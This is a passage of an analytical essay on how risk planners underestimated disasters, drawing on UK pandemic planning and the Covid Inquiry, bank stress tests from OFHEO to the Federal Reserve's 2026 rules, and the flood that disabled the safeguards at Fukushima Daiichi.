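Hancock and several government departments described Covid-19 to the Inquiry as a "black swan", in Nassim Taleb's sense of a catastrophe so far outside past experience that nobody could reasonably have expected it. Hallett rejected the description. SARS and MERS were both recent, she wrote, so another coronavirus outbreak, even a pandemic, was foreseeable. She called the absence of such a scenario "a fundamental error" by the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat.

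Hallett thinks it was rational to have scenarios for both an influenza pandemic and a small SARS-like outbreak, but she criticises the planning for excluding everything else. Although this is easier to say with hindsight, her main evidence dates from before 2020. The government's own advisers had declined to put a limit on how bad a new infection might be, and two coronaviruses had already caused deadly outbreaks. Experts throughout the West considered influenza the greatest danger, and Hallett agrees that it was and still is. She also accepts that no government can foresee every emergency.

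### The officials' defence

Hammond defended the system by arguing that a government cannot reasonably plan for everything that might happen, so Britain used risk assessments to identify capabilities that it could adapt rapidly in a real emergency. She also said that preparing several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources, and that her secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity".

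Hallett replied that when Covid-19 arrived, the government abandoned its strategy rather than adapting it, and improvised a lockdown. Planning for influenza had not led anyone to build large-scale testing or contact tracing, so there was little to adapt. As for resources, she wrote that being unprepared would cost vastly more than preparing.

Whitty and Vallance also wanted general capabilities instead of a separate plan for every virus. But planners can hardly tell which capabilities are general by looking at one disease. An influenza scenario draws attention to antiviral drugs, vaccines and hospital beds, while a scenario in which a virus like SARS spread widely would have drawn attention to testing, tracing and quarantine. Adding that second scenario could have revealed the difference, and would have cost far less than planning for everything. Ministers might not have paid for the capabilities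 it showed they needed, though, since the government had not updated even its influenza strategy in the eight years before Covid-19.

### The engineers' review

In January 2021 the secretariat asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to carry out the first external review of its method. The academy's *NSRA Methodology Review* (2023), which it had delivered to the government in September 2021, lists the questions officials wanted answered. One was whether to replace the single pandemic influenza scenario with several pandemic scenarios.

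Officials had assumed that capabilities built for the worst case would also deal with milder, more probable versions of the same risk. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which consulted more than 130 people and organisations, warned against relying on this because different versions of a risk can require different responses. It advised the government to develop a range of scenarios for each risk.

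A single scenario can also make a group of risks look less likely than it is. Suppose that a pandemic could take ten independent forms, each with a 2% chance of occurring in the next five years. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Officials who scored only one form would place it in the 1–5% band of the current risk register, while the chance of any pandemic belongs in the 5–25% band.

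The academy also recommended that officials stop setting priorities mainly by likelihood. They can estimate it fairly well for floods, which are frequent and have long records, but much less well for pandemics or terrorist attacks. The academy proposed testing a different chart that would plot each risk by its impact and how well prepared the country is for it. Risks with high impact and low preparedness would get attention first, and a risk would move across the chart as preparations improved.

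Hallett, Walport and Vallance supported giving likelihood less weight. If a government ignored likelihood altogether, it would have no reason to spend more on a disaster expected every 20 years than on an equally harmful one expected every 20,000. The academy kept likelihood as a secondary consideration, especially for natural hazards and for risks where the country cannot expand its response quickly.

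The government's thinking about likelihood also caused problems during the crisis. Mark Sedwill, then head of the civil service, told the Inquiry that the government was slow to act in early 2020. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, he said it had focused too much on how likely the reasonable worst case was and too little on what was likely to happen.

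### What had changed by late 2026

The government replaced the influenza scenario in its 2022 assessment. A page of that assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), describes a pandemic caused by a new pathogen, without specifying how the disease spreads. In the Cabinet Office's more detailed online register entry, 4% of the people who fall ill need hospital care and 2.5% die, and the emergency lasts at least nine months.

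The health department's new *Pandemic preparedness strategy* takes its worst case from the 2025 risk register, in which half the population falls ill, 1.34 million people go to hospital and 840,000 die. The 2011 influenza strategy also assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of them would die. Officials have widened the cause of the pandemic from influenza to any unknown pathogen but left its severity almost unchanged. Hallett wanted the government to prepare options for fatality rates from 0.01% to 10% and beyond. A disease that spread as widely but killed 10% of the people who fell ill would cause about 3.4 million deaths.

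The current risk register, which the UK government published on 14 July 2026, keeps the assumption that up to half the population will fall ill. The accompanying guide notes that the true share could be higher or lower, depending on the pathogen. The register still has a separate entry for smaller outbreaks of emerging diseases, with Ebola and hantavirus as examples.

In its January 2025 response to Hallett, the UK Government (2025) broadly agreed with her recommendations and accepted that planning should not rest on one scenario alone. It now updates the classified assessment several times a year and invites more challenge from outside experts. But it rejected her proposal to stop putting a single department in charge of preparing for emergencies that affect the whole country. Its *Module 1 Implementation Update* says that the responsible departments have the expertise and contacts, and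 that duplicating their work at the centre could cause confusion. The Cabinet Office now has a larger role, and by March 2026 officials had drafted arrangements for making decisions in each catastrophic emergency, according to the UK Government.

*Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) includes the scenario that was missing in 2019. The UK Health Security Agency released it in June 2026, its first such assessment. Pulse Today, a magazine for family doctors, reports that the agency's worst case for a novel coronavirus is a global pandemic that overwhelms health services and forces them to cancel routine care. The assessment also covers diseases that spread through food, blood, physical contact and insects. This is a much wider range of hazards, but each still has a single reasonable worst case.

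The new pandemic strategy replaced the 2011 document in 2026. It organises preparations by route of transmission, and National Health Executive lists plans for mass testing, contact tracing, larger stocks of laboratory supplies and a draft law covering different kinds of pathogen. These measures address the fatalism of the old strategy, but many are still commitments. The programme runs until 2030, and the UK Government describes it as a strategy for rebuilding readiness, not a plan for responding to a pandemic.

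### Exercise Pegasus and Crimson Contagion

In autumn 2025 the government tested its preparations in Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic simulation ever held in Britain. Thousands of people from all four nations took part. They worked on the emergence of a disease on 18 September, its containment on 9 October and the mitigation of its effects on 30 October, according to a ministerial statement to Parliament reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). The disease was caused by a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis.

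The choice of virus made Pegasus a better test than another influenza exercise, because participants could not simply follow the old plan. They also had to practise containment, which the 2011 strategy had dismissed as almost hopeless. In a written statement published by UK Parliament, ministers maintain that the lessons from Pegasus apply to other diseases and routes of transmission, but an exercise with a single virus cannot establish that.

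The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* calls for a national exercise at least every three years, covering a pandemic from the first outbreak through several waves. Ministers planned a fourth phase of the Pegasus exercise, on recovery, for summer 2026. They promised a full report that winter, according to a January 2026 debate published on Parallel Parliament (2026). The new strategy already draws on early findings from the first three phases.

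The US Department of Health and Human Services led a comparable exercise, Crimson Contagion, from January to August 2019. In the scenario, travellers returning from China brought a new influenza virus to Chicago. 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died, about half the number who later died of Covid-19. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge, states disagreed about closing schools, and the country could not produce enough protective equipment and other medical supplies.

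All these problems returned in 2020, so the exercise had revealed them even though it used influenza. The department had a draft report by October 2019, marked not for disclosure, and the *New York Times* made it public the following March. White House officials defended their record by pointing to increased funding for pandemic threats in early 2020 and to a September 2019 executive order meant to improve influenza vaccines.

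## How bank tests turn a severe shock into a small loss

The British pandemic planners prepared for the wrong kind of emergency. A bank stress test can use the right kind of scenario, at a reasonable severity, and still underestimate losses if its loss model is too optimistic.

This happened with an American test that ran from 2002 to 2008. According to Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), it was the only stress test that US supervisors tied to a capital requirement before the financial crisis. The three economists, who worked at regional Federal Reserve banks, rebuilt the main part of the test to find out what had gone wrong.

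### The test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies that the US Congress set up to support the mortgage market. They buy home loans from lenders or guarantee them, covering investors' losses if borrowers default. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. A 1992 law created their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to use a stress test to set their minimum capital. The companies had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of stress, plus another 30% to cover management and operating failures.

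OFHEO took almost a decade to develop the test, which came into force in the third quarter of 2002. In a paper that Fannie Mae published, Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded that a company meeting the standard had "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. In all 24 quarters that the test applied, both companies reported more capital than it required. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

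The law required the test to start from the worst past loss on mortgages made over at least two years in neighbouring states that together had at least 5% of the US population. OFHEO chose loans made in 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma.

OFHEO then used a 10% sample of the companies' loans made between 1979 and 1997 to fit equations that estimated how likely a borrower was, in each quarter, to default or to repay early. The equations took account of the loan's age, its size relative to the price of the house, and the chance that the house had become worth less than the debt. They also included whether the borrower was an investor and whether the borrower had passed up good chances to refinance. OFHEO adjusted the equations so that the losses they predicted bore a reasonable relation to those of 1983–84.

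Every quarter, OFHEO ran the companies' current mortgages through these equations. It assumed that house prices would follow the path they took in the West South Central region, which includes Texas, from 1984 to 1993. It ran the test once with a sharp rise in interest rates and once with a sharp fall, and used the larger of the two capital requirements. Finally, it set the losses on defaulted loans against the companies' guarantee fees.

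On this path, house prices rose by 2% over the first two and a half years before falling 11% from their peak. The actual national drop after 2006 was almost 18%. Suppose a family borrows $180,000 to buy a $200,000 house. On OFHEO's path, the house is still worth about $181,600 at the bottom, slightly more than the original loan. After an 18% fall it is worth $164,000, and the family owes more than that unless it has repaid at least $16,000. The initial rise also made the test milder, because mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years.

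### Equations from an earlier mortgage market

To test the equations separately from the price scenario, Frame and colleagues ran the original model with actual house prices and interest rates. They used a commercial database to identify the companies' loans and focused on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the business.

Even with the right shock, the model forecast that about 0.5% of the loans would default within two years. The actual two-year rate was four to five times that, about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. No change to the house-price scenario could have removed that error.

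OFHEO never re-estimated the equations while the test was in force, although borrowers' behaviour had changed. In data from before 2000, people who had borrowed more than 90% of the price of their home were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, they were 16 times as likely.

Frame and colleagues re-estimated the equations every quarter, using the latest seven years of data. This alone cut the forecast errors by about half during the housing bust. They then added credit scores, missing income documents and local unemployment, and replaced regional house prices with county ones. The new version captured the steep rise in defaults in 2006 and 2007, and its forecasts one quarter ahead were too high from 2008 to 2010. Unemployment and county prices improved the forecasts the most. Credit scores and documentation, which feature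 heavily in popular accounts of the crisis, made no significant difference to the forecasts for these loans.

County prices matter because an average can hide the places where people default. If prices fall by 15% everywhere, a borrower who has just put down a 20% deposit still has some equity. If they fall by 30% in half the counties and stay level in the rest, the average fall is the same, but half of these borrowers owe more than their homes are worth.

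### Updating the model or making the scenario harsher

Frame and colleagues next ran the full ten-year test with all three models. They repeated it using the actual fall in house prices instead of OFHEO's path, and looked for the date when the estimated loss first exceeded 0.45% of the loans, the legal minimum capital for guarantees.

| Model | Warning date on OFHEO's price path | Warning date on the actual price path | Estimated loss in the third quarter of 2008, on OFHEO's path |
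|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Around the start of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | Late 2007 | Second half of 2006 | 3.7% |

The original test would have given its warning in the quarter when the companies collapsed. Either updating the equations or using the harsher price path would have brought the warning forward by about three quarters. Making both changes and adding the extra variables would have brought it forward by about two years. Frame and colleagues put the estimated loss at 0.67% in the third quarter of 2006, but elsewhere they date the warning to the end of that year.

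OFHEO deserves more blame for the old equations than for the mild scenario. Its staff could have re-estimated the equations with data available at the time, but they could not have known that prices would fall by 18%. The national price indices contained no fall of that size, and most other experts failed to foresee one. Frame and colleagues say the mild scenario explains why the companies failed but is not in itself a reason to condemn the test. They do criticise the assumption that prices would rise at first.

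The effect of keeping the old equations also grew over time. Switching to the actual price path added about 2 percentage points to the forecast ten-year default rate in every quarter. Re-estimating the equations added 1 to 3 points up to 2006, and about 6 points by the end of 2008.

Until the beginning of 2008, the original model showed no loss on these mortgages, because guarantee fees of about 0.2% a year came to more than the estimated losses from ten years of stress. By this calculation, the companies could have survived a housing slump with no capital behind the loans. The fixed legal minimum was stricter. It required Freddie Mac as a whole to hold capital of between 3% and 4.5% of assets between 2003 and 2007, while the stress test never required more than 2%.

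### Loans that did not exist yet

Even the best version of the test gave no warning before 2006. Its results, taken literally, meant the companies could have survived the same housing bust two years earlier with no capital. Frame and colleagues find this implausible because the lending standards in their data had changed only modestly.

OFHEO tested only the mortgages that the companies already had, so a test in 2005 could not include loans made in 2006 and 2007. Loans from those two years, when house prices were near their peak, made up more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008. In the third quarter of 2008, the expected loss under the best model was 5.6% on these loans, compared with 1.4% on loans from 2004 and 0.3% on loans from 2003.

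OFHEO had left out new business on purpose. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, advised against including it because any assumptions about future loans would be speculative. Such assumptions would be speculative, but leaving the loans out amounts to assuming that they will do no harm.

An earlier warning might not have prevented a crisis either. OFHEO would have had to make the companies raise a lot of capital quickly, charge more for guarantees or shrink their business. Any of these would have made mortgages harder to get just as house prices were falling.

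### Losses that spread

Large banks own many kinds of assets, so their loss models also have to assume how far those assets will fall together. Statisticians measure this by correlation, which is 0 when two prices move independently and 1 when they move in lockstep. For *n* investments of equal risk, each with standard deviation *σ*, and the same correlation *ρ* between every pair, the standard deviation of the total is

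*σ* × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For example, a bank might have ten investments, each with a standard deviation of £1 million. If the correlation between each pair is 0.2, the standard deviation of the total is £5.3 million. If the correlation rises to 0.8, the standard deviation of the total rises 71% to £9.1 million, although no single investment has become riskier.

In his 2009 speech, Haldane said that correlations "invariably head towards one" in a crisis. A model that uses correlations from calm years therefore relies on diversification that disappears when the bank needs it. He also cited a 2005 survey in which only a small minority of financial firms considered the effect of several shocks at once.

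Haldane then estimated how much riskier each big British bank became when other banks were in trouble too. He used share prices to calculate each bank's value at risk, here the loss it should exceed in only one case in ten. The estimate rose by about 40% for the median bank and almost doubled for some.

An increase of that size can determine whether a bank survives. A bank whose assets are worth 20 times its capital becomes insolvent if it loses 5% of them. If its model puts the worst loss at 4%, the bank seems safe, but a loss 40% larger would be 5.6%, which is more than its capital.

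Losses spread between banks partly because banks lend to one another, so one bank's failure leaves others with bad debts. Losses also spread through fire sales, in which banks have to sell assets quickly and push prices down. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 5, and its lenders will not let its assets exceed 20 times its capital. It loses 1 on bad loans, which leaves assets of 99 and capital of 4. It has to sell assets worth 19 to get back to the limit. If many banks sell at once and prices fall by 2%, it loses another 1.6 on the 80 it has kept. Its total loss is 2.6 instead of 1, which puts it over the limit again, so it has to sell more.

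A funding run can start the same process. Depositors and other lenders who fear that a bank may fail take their money out, and the bank has to sell assets to pay them. A model that treats the bank's funding as stable leaves out these sales and the losses they cause.

Haldane proposed that the authorities collect the banks' first results, work out how the banks' reactions would affect one another, and then test the banks again. No single bank has the information needed to work out these effects. He said that understanding the full consequences of the investment bank Lehman Brothers' failure in 2008 would have required a map of the entire financial network, which even the authorities could not realistically have.

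### The Bank of England's 2021 test

David Aikman, a former Bank of England economist, writes in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) that many official tests still leave out these effects. His main example is the Bank of England's 2021 test, which added another global recession to the damage from Covid-19. He calculated that global growth fell by about seven standard deviations at the start of the scenario. In the test, the banks' main capital ratio dropped by five to six percentage points, and every major bank stayed above the level it needed to pass.

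Aikman describes a shock of seven standard deviations as broadly comparable to the collapse of 2020, although a shock of that size sounds almost impossible. That year investors rushed to turn their assets into cash, and the main financial markets stabilised only after central banks intervened on a huge scale. The 2021 test included a recession of similar size but little of that market disorder.

Aikman lists several optimistic assumptions in these tests. Banks can still borrow, though at higher rates. No large foreign bank collapses in a disorderly way, nor do investment funds or other lenders outside the banking system. Banks know in advance when the recession will reach its lowest point. They also use their capital buffers as intended and cut dividends, although in the pandemic the Bank of England did not trust them to do so and restricted dividends itself. Many of the loss estimates come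 from the banks' own models, which mostly rely on data from calm periods or from crises in which governments helped.

He describes a stress test as a function, Δ*k* = *f*(*S*), where *S* is the severity of the scenario and Δ*k* is the resulting change in bank capital. He thinks *f* is too flat for extreme shocks, so making the scenario harsher adds much less to the loss than it should.

Some regulators defend harsh scenarios as a way to make up for optimistic models. This could give the banking system roughly the right amount of capital overall, but it does not put that capital in the right banks. A bank that depends on nervous short-term lenders needs a much larger correction than one with stable deposits, and a deeper recession in the scenario will not necessarily provide it. Aikman adds that constant good news may encourage banks and investors to take more risks.

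The rival explanation is that banks passed because they had become stronger. The Bank of England's 2016 test found that Royal Bank of Scotland, Barclays and Standard Chartered did not have enough capital. The 2017 test was the first since the tests began in 2014 in which no bank had to improve its position. A useful test should lead weak banks to raise capital and then pass. Aikman agrees that the tests after 2008 helped to rebuild the banks, but he doubts that this explains how little damage they suffered in the 2021 scenario.

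Aikman's other evidence points the same way but doesn't prove it. A measure based on share prices suggested that the major British banks would be £50–60 billion short of capital in a crisis. However, it assumed a 20% fall in global share prices, a different shock from the one in the official test, and Aikman accepts that such measures are imperfect. In October 2020 the IMF, which does not supervise banks, found that the main capital ratio of about 30% of the world's most important banks would fall below 8% in its own scenario. Those banks were in many countries, so this does not show what the British result should have been.

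The banks' survival in 2020 does not show which explanation is right, because governments and central banks gave so much support. Both may be partly right. British banks could have been much safer than in 2007 while the test still understated what such a recession would cost them without a rescue.

### Interest rates before Silicon Valley Bank failed

OFHEO's test had one advantage over the later American tests, because it always included both a rise and a fall in interest rates. The Federal Reserve's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 were deep recessions with short-term rates close to zero and falling long-term rates. Central banks usually cut rates in a recession, but high inflation led the Federal Reserve to raise its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to at least 4.5% by February 2023.

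Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served many technology companies, had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold about $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

Silicon Valley Bank had grown quickly, and its first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024. But the 2022 and 2023 scenarios would have been little help, because they assumed falling interest rates, which make existing bonds more valuable.

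A scenario with rising rates might not have been enough either. A bank can often avoid a loss on a bond by holding it until the borrower repays, but only if depositors leave their money in the bank. The test would have needed both a rise in rates and a loss model that allowed for a run.

### Publishing the model

The equations in OFHEO's stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac went out of date partly because they were written into a regulation. The 1992 law required OFHEO to invite public comment on the test and to describe it in enough detail for anyone with the data to run it. OFHEO published every equation and parameter in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Its acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box" and that the companies had to be able to work out their future capital requirements.

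As a result, materially changing the model meant amending a rule that had taken more than five years to go from first proposal to final version. Frame and colleagues think this, along with the companies' political power, discouraged OFHEO from updating the model. The difficulty of amending the rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OFHEO made technical amendments to it in December 2006 without re-estimating the equations. Publication did give Frame and colleagues the original equations they needed to test what had gone wrong.

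The Federal Reserve announced a revision of its stress test in December 2024, and banking groups sued it the same month to demand more transparency and a greater say. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish its models and to consult the public on scenarios and important changes to the models. According to Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency*, the proposal would have it release the scenarios by 15 October for at least 30 days of comment and the final version by the following 15 February.

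The board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026, largely as proposed. Bao Yilong (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the Federal Reserve expects the rules to make capital requirements vary about half as much from year to year, without materially changing their overall level. One change makes the test tougher by applying two different market shocks each year to banks with large trading businesses and counting the larger loss.

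Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that the proposals would "promote due process", according to Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (October 2025)*. The test determines how much capital a bank must hold, so there is a good case for letting the bank see and challenge the calculation. Banking groups also say outside comment will make the test more accurate.

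Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, cast the only vote against both the proposals and the final rules. In *Statement on Stress Test Proposal* (2025), he cited OFHEO as a warning of what happens when every change needs a long consultation. He expects banks to object to assumptions that raise their capital requirements but not to those that are too mild, so their comments would push the models toward milder assumptions.

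He also expects banks to exploit the errors they find. Suppose the published model puts the loss on one kind of loan at 2% when the true figure is 6%. If a bank moves $10 billion into those loans from others whose 6% loss is modelled correctly, its projected loss falls by $400 million, but it is no safer. If many banks do this, they all end up with the same risk. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, lawmakers complained that the Federal Reserve was giving banks the "answer key".

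In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) objected to the new loss models as well as to publishing them. He calculated that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised the banks' projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve said in its proposal that changes to the model of banks' income would largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model would rely on the industry's own estimates.

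Barr complained that the new mortgage model leaves out regional differences in losses. In the OFHEO case, county house prices were among the additions that most improved the forecasts. He also pointed out that the Federal Reserve's test ignores contagion between large banks. He wanted cautious assumptions elsewhere to make up for this, and said the new models removed some of them. New restrictions on the scenarios would also make it harder to test unusual dangers, such as a recession with rising interest rates.

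Barr (2026) said in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that the board's decision to freeze capital buffers until 2027 was the stagnation he had predicted. But the freeze is temporary, and the final rules require consultation only on material changes to the models. If routine re-estimation does not count as material, Federal Reserve staff can still re-estimate the models every year, which OFHEO never did.

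Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reports that the banks' total capital fell by less in the 2026 test than in any other since the 2020 reform. Stronger banks, more lenient models or an easier scenario could explain this, so the results do not show whether the test has become too mild. Barr had described the scenario first proposed for 2026 as one of the less stressful so far.

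Barr would prefer to stop using the test to set binding capital requirements, and to raise other requirements to make up the difference. Supervisors could then change the models quickly and try several scenarios without affecting how much capital each bank must hold. But a bad result would no longer automatically force a bank to hold more capital, so supervisors would have to be willing to act on it.

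## Why design standards lag behind the hazard

A design basis can be even harder to change than OFHEO's mortgage equations were, because once a power station is built, a higher flood estimate may mean rebuilding part of it.

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) repeatedly recalculated how high a tsunami could be at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, but the figure in the plant's licence stayed the same for 45 years.

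| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height at the shore | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tsunami from Chile in 1960 | 3.1 m | Put the seawater pumps at 4 m and the main buildings at 10 m or more |
| 2002 | Standard method of Japan's civil engineers | 5.7 m | Raised the pump motors |
| 2008 | Large earthquake directly off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 m, and up to 15.7 m on land | Asked for more research |
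| 2008 | Repeat of the tsunami of 869 | 8.7–9.2 m | Asked for more research and looked for old deposits |
| 2009 | Standard method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m | Raised the pumps again |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 13 m, and up to 15.5 m or more on land | |

### A design tsunami from one event

When TEPCO obtained its first permit in 1966, Japan had no guideline for tsunamis at nuclear plants, so the designers used past observations. They set the design tsunami at 3.122 m, the height the water had reached in 1960 at Onahama port, 50 km south of the site. That tsunami had crossed the Pacific from Chile after the strongest earthquake ever measured. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) remarks that giving the height to the nearest millimetre suggested an accuracy that is impossible even today.

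The ground at the Fukushima Daiichi site was originally 30 to 35 m above the sea. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), TEPCO dug away more than 20 m of soil and rock. It put the main buildings of four reactors at 10 m, those of the other two at 13 m, and the seawater pumps at 4 m. The lower site made it cheaper to pump up cooling water and easier to bring in heavy equipment by sea, and it let the builders reach firm rock. The plant was designed for a tsunami of 3.1 m, so a height of 10 m seemed ample.

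Much larger tsunamis had struck further north, one of them reaching 38 m. But there was no record of a great earthquake along the Fukushima stretch of the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under Japan. The designers took the lack of a record as a sign that the danger was low.

A few centuries of records could not support that conclusion. Even with a perfect 400-year record, a plant that runs for the next 40 years has a 1-in-11 chance of meeting a tsunami larger than any in the record, by the formula for new records. Nuclear plants are usually meant to withstand events that occur about once in 10,000 years. The IAEA notes that engineers elsewhere compensated for short records by increasing the magnitude of the largest known earthquake and assuming it could strike at the point nearest the site. They also looked at similar faults in other countries. Earthquakes above magnitude 9 had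 already struck the edge of the Pacific in Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964.

### A higher estimate that nobody reviewed

In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunamis. Engineers using it simulate many possible earthquakes, varying the position, depth and angle of the fault, and design for the highest wave. TEPCO ran 145 simulations, and the highest wave was 5.7 m, from a slightly stronger version of an earthquake that had struck off Fukushima in 1938.

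The method TEPCO used for Fukushima Daiichi specified in advance where earthquakes could start. It relied on past events, so it included no source in the trench directly opposite the plant. TEPCO could have run thousands more simulations without finding the danger, because none of them would have included an earthquake starting there.

The new tsunami estimate was 1.7 m above the level of the seawater pumps, so TEPCO raised the pump motors. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew of the new figure but never formally received or reviewed it. In March 2011, the plant's licence still listed a tsunami height of 3.122 m. The Carnegie Endowment's *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) reports that some Japanese officials said NISA had no power to impose new tsunami standards on an existing plant, but some industry executives said it did.

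Japan also did not require regular full reviews of a site's hazards, though several other countries had done so since the 1990s. New seismic guidelines in 2006 required plants to withstand any tsunami that could be "appropriately postulated", but did not specify how rare a tsunami that included. NISA then asked for new assessments but prioritised earthquakes, and the tsunami assessments for three of the Fukushima reactors were not due until 2016. In February 2011 it allowed the oldest reactor to run for another ten years after a review that dealt mainly with ageing equipment.

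### The tsunami of 869 and the calculations of 2008

In 869 a tsunami flooded the plain around Sendai, north of the plant. Synolakis and Kânoğlu point out that a 1974 catalogue of Pacific tsunamis included it, with references to 19 earlier studies, although some people later said that nobody had documented it until 2001. In 2001, researchers added an estimate of how often such tsunamis came, using the layers of sediment they left behind to suggest an interval of 800 to 1,100 years.

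In 2002 the Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. But the Central Disaster Management Council, another government body, decided not to plan for a large earthquake where none had been recorded.

Evidence from abroad supported the first view. An earthquake off Sumatra caused the Indian Ocean tsunami in 2004, and within four years two studies had argued that magnitude 9 earthquakes could occur wherever one tectonic plate slides under another. Disaster planners in Japan do not appear to have considered these studies, according to the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014).

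In spring 2008 TEPCO calculated how high a tsunami could reach at its Fukushima plant if the official earthquake warning was right. The warning did not include a model of the wave, so TEPCO took one from an 1896 earthquake further north and moved it to the trench off Fukushima. The calculated water level was 8.4 to 10.2 m in front of the reactors and 15.7 m at the southern end of the site, where the ground was at 10 m. A second calculation, based on the tsunami of 869, gave 8.7 to 9.2 m, which would have submerged the pumps but not reached the main buildings.

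TEPCO took no protective measures in response. It later gave three main reasons: there was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, neither the engineers' method nor the disaster council assumed one, and scientists had not settled the source of the 869 tsunami. In June 2009 it asked the civil engineers' society to study the question, and it expected the study to take about three years.

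TEPCO also searched the coast for sediment from the tsunami of 869. It found some north of the plant but none to the south, and concluded that the wave model needed more work. Synolakis and Kânoğlu cite a Japanese seismologist who had a simpler explanation for the lack of evidence at the site itself: a high cliff had stood there, and TEPCO had removed much of it to build the plant.

TEPCO gave NISA the higher estimates on 7 March 2011. According to *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Kageyama, 2012), TEPCO brought a three-page paper marked "handle with care" to a meeting that lasted 30 to 40 minutes. The paper listed the standard method's estimate and newer ones of up to about 10 m. TEPCO promised a new assessment of the plant by October. Masaru Kobayashi, who headed NISA's earthquake safety section, said he told the company to respond quickly if the numbers were true, but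 NISA ordered no immediate action.

Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. The largest tsunami wave was about 13 m high when it reached the plant, and water rose to about 15.5 m around the first four reactors.

### How one flood disabled every safeguard

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so pumps must go on cooling it. When the earthquake struck Fukushima, the three running reactors shut down automatically. The earthquake cut all the power lines to the plant, and the 12 available emergency diesel generators started as intended.

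The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes after the earthquake and knocked out 11 of the 12 generators. Most were in basements. Most also needed seawater for cooling, and the flood had disabled the seawater pumps. Batteries should have kept the instruments working, but water also reached the batteries of three reactors.

Putting a generator on higher ground did not help if the equipment that delivered its power flooded. In the 1990s TEPCO had installed three generators on ground floors, cooled by air instead of seawater. Two stayed dry, but the switchboards that connected them to the reactors were in a basement and flooded. For the same reason, workers who later brought in power trucks had almost nowhere to plug them in.

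The IAEA found that the plant's power supply formally met the international requirements for backups. Those requirements mainly protected against the failure of a single part. The flood caused a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards at once.

Suppose a plant has two generators in its basement, and each has a 1-in-100 chance of failing in an emergency. If the failures are independent, both generators will fail in one emergency in 10,000 on average. But if one emergency in 1,000 brings a flood that ruins everything in the basement, both will fail at least ten times as often.

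| Arrangement | Chance of losing all generators |
|---|---|
| Two generators, no flood risk | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two in the basement | About 1 in 910 |
| Three in the basement | About 1 in 1,000 |
| One in the basement, one safe from floods | About 1 in 9,100 |

Moving one of the two basement generators to a safe place, together with its switchgear and cooling, cuts the risk by nine-tenths, whereas adding a third generator to the basement hardly reduces it.

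The third air-cooled generator at Fukushima had this kind of protection. It was on the ground floor of a separate building, and its switchboard also survived. Workers used the generator to power both reactors at the northern end of the site, which were safely cold by 20 March. Those reactors had been shut down before the earthquake and stood 3 m higher than the others, so the generator's protection may not be the only reason they fared better.

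The site also had a cliff-edge effect, a jump from little damage to disaster when water passes a limit. Water that stopped just below the 10 m ground level would have left the rooms dry. But openings near ground level were not watertight, so any higher water could pour down into the basements that held the electrical equipment. At the fifth reactor, a flood less than 1.5 m deep disabled the main switchgear.

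Without power or cooling, the fuel in the first reactor began to suffer damage within about three hours of the tsunami. All three reactors that had been running melted down within three days. Hydrogen gas produced by the overheated fuel exploded and wrecked three reactor buildings.

### A plant that began with a wide margin

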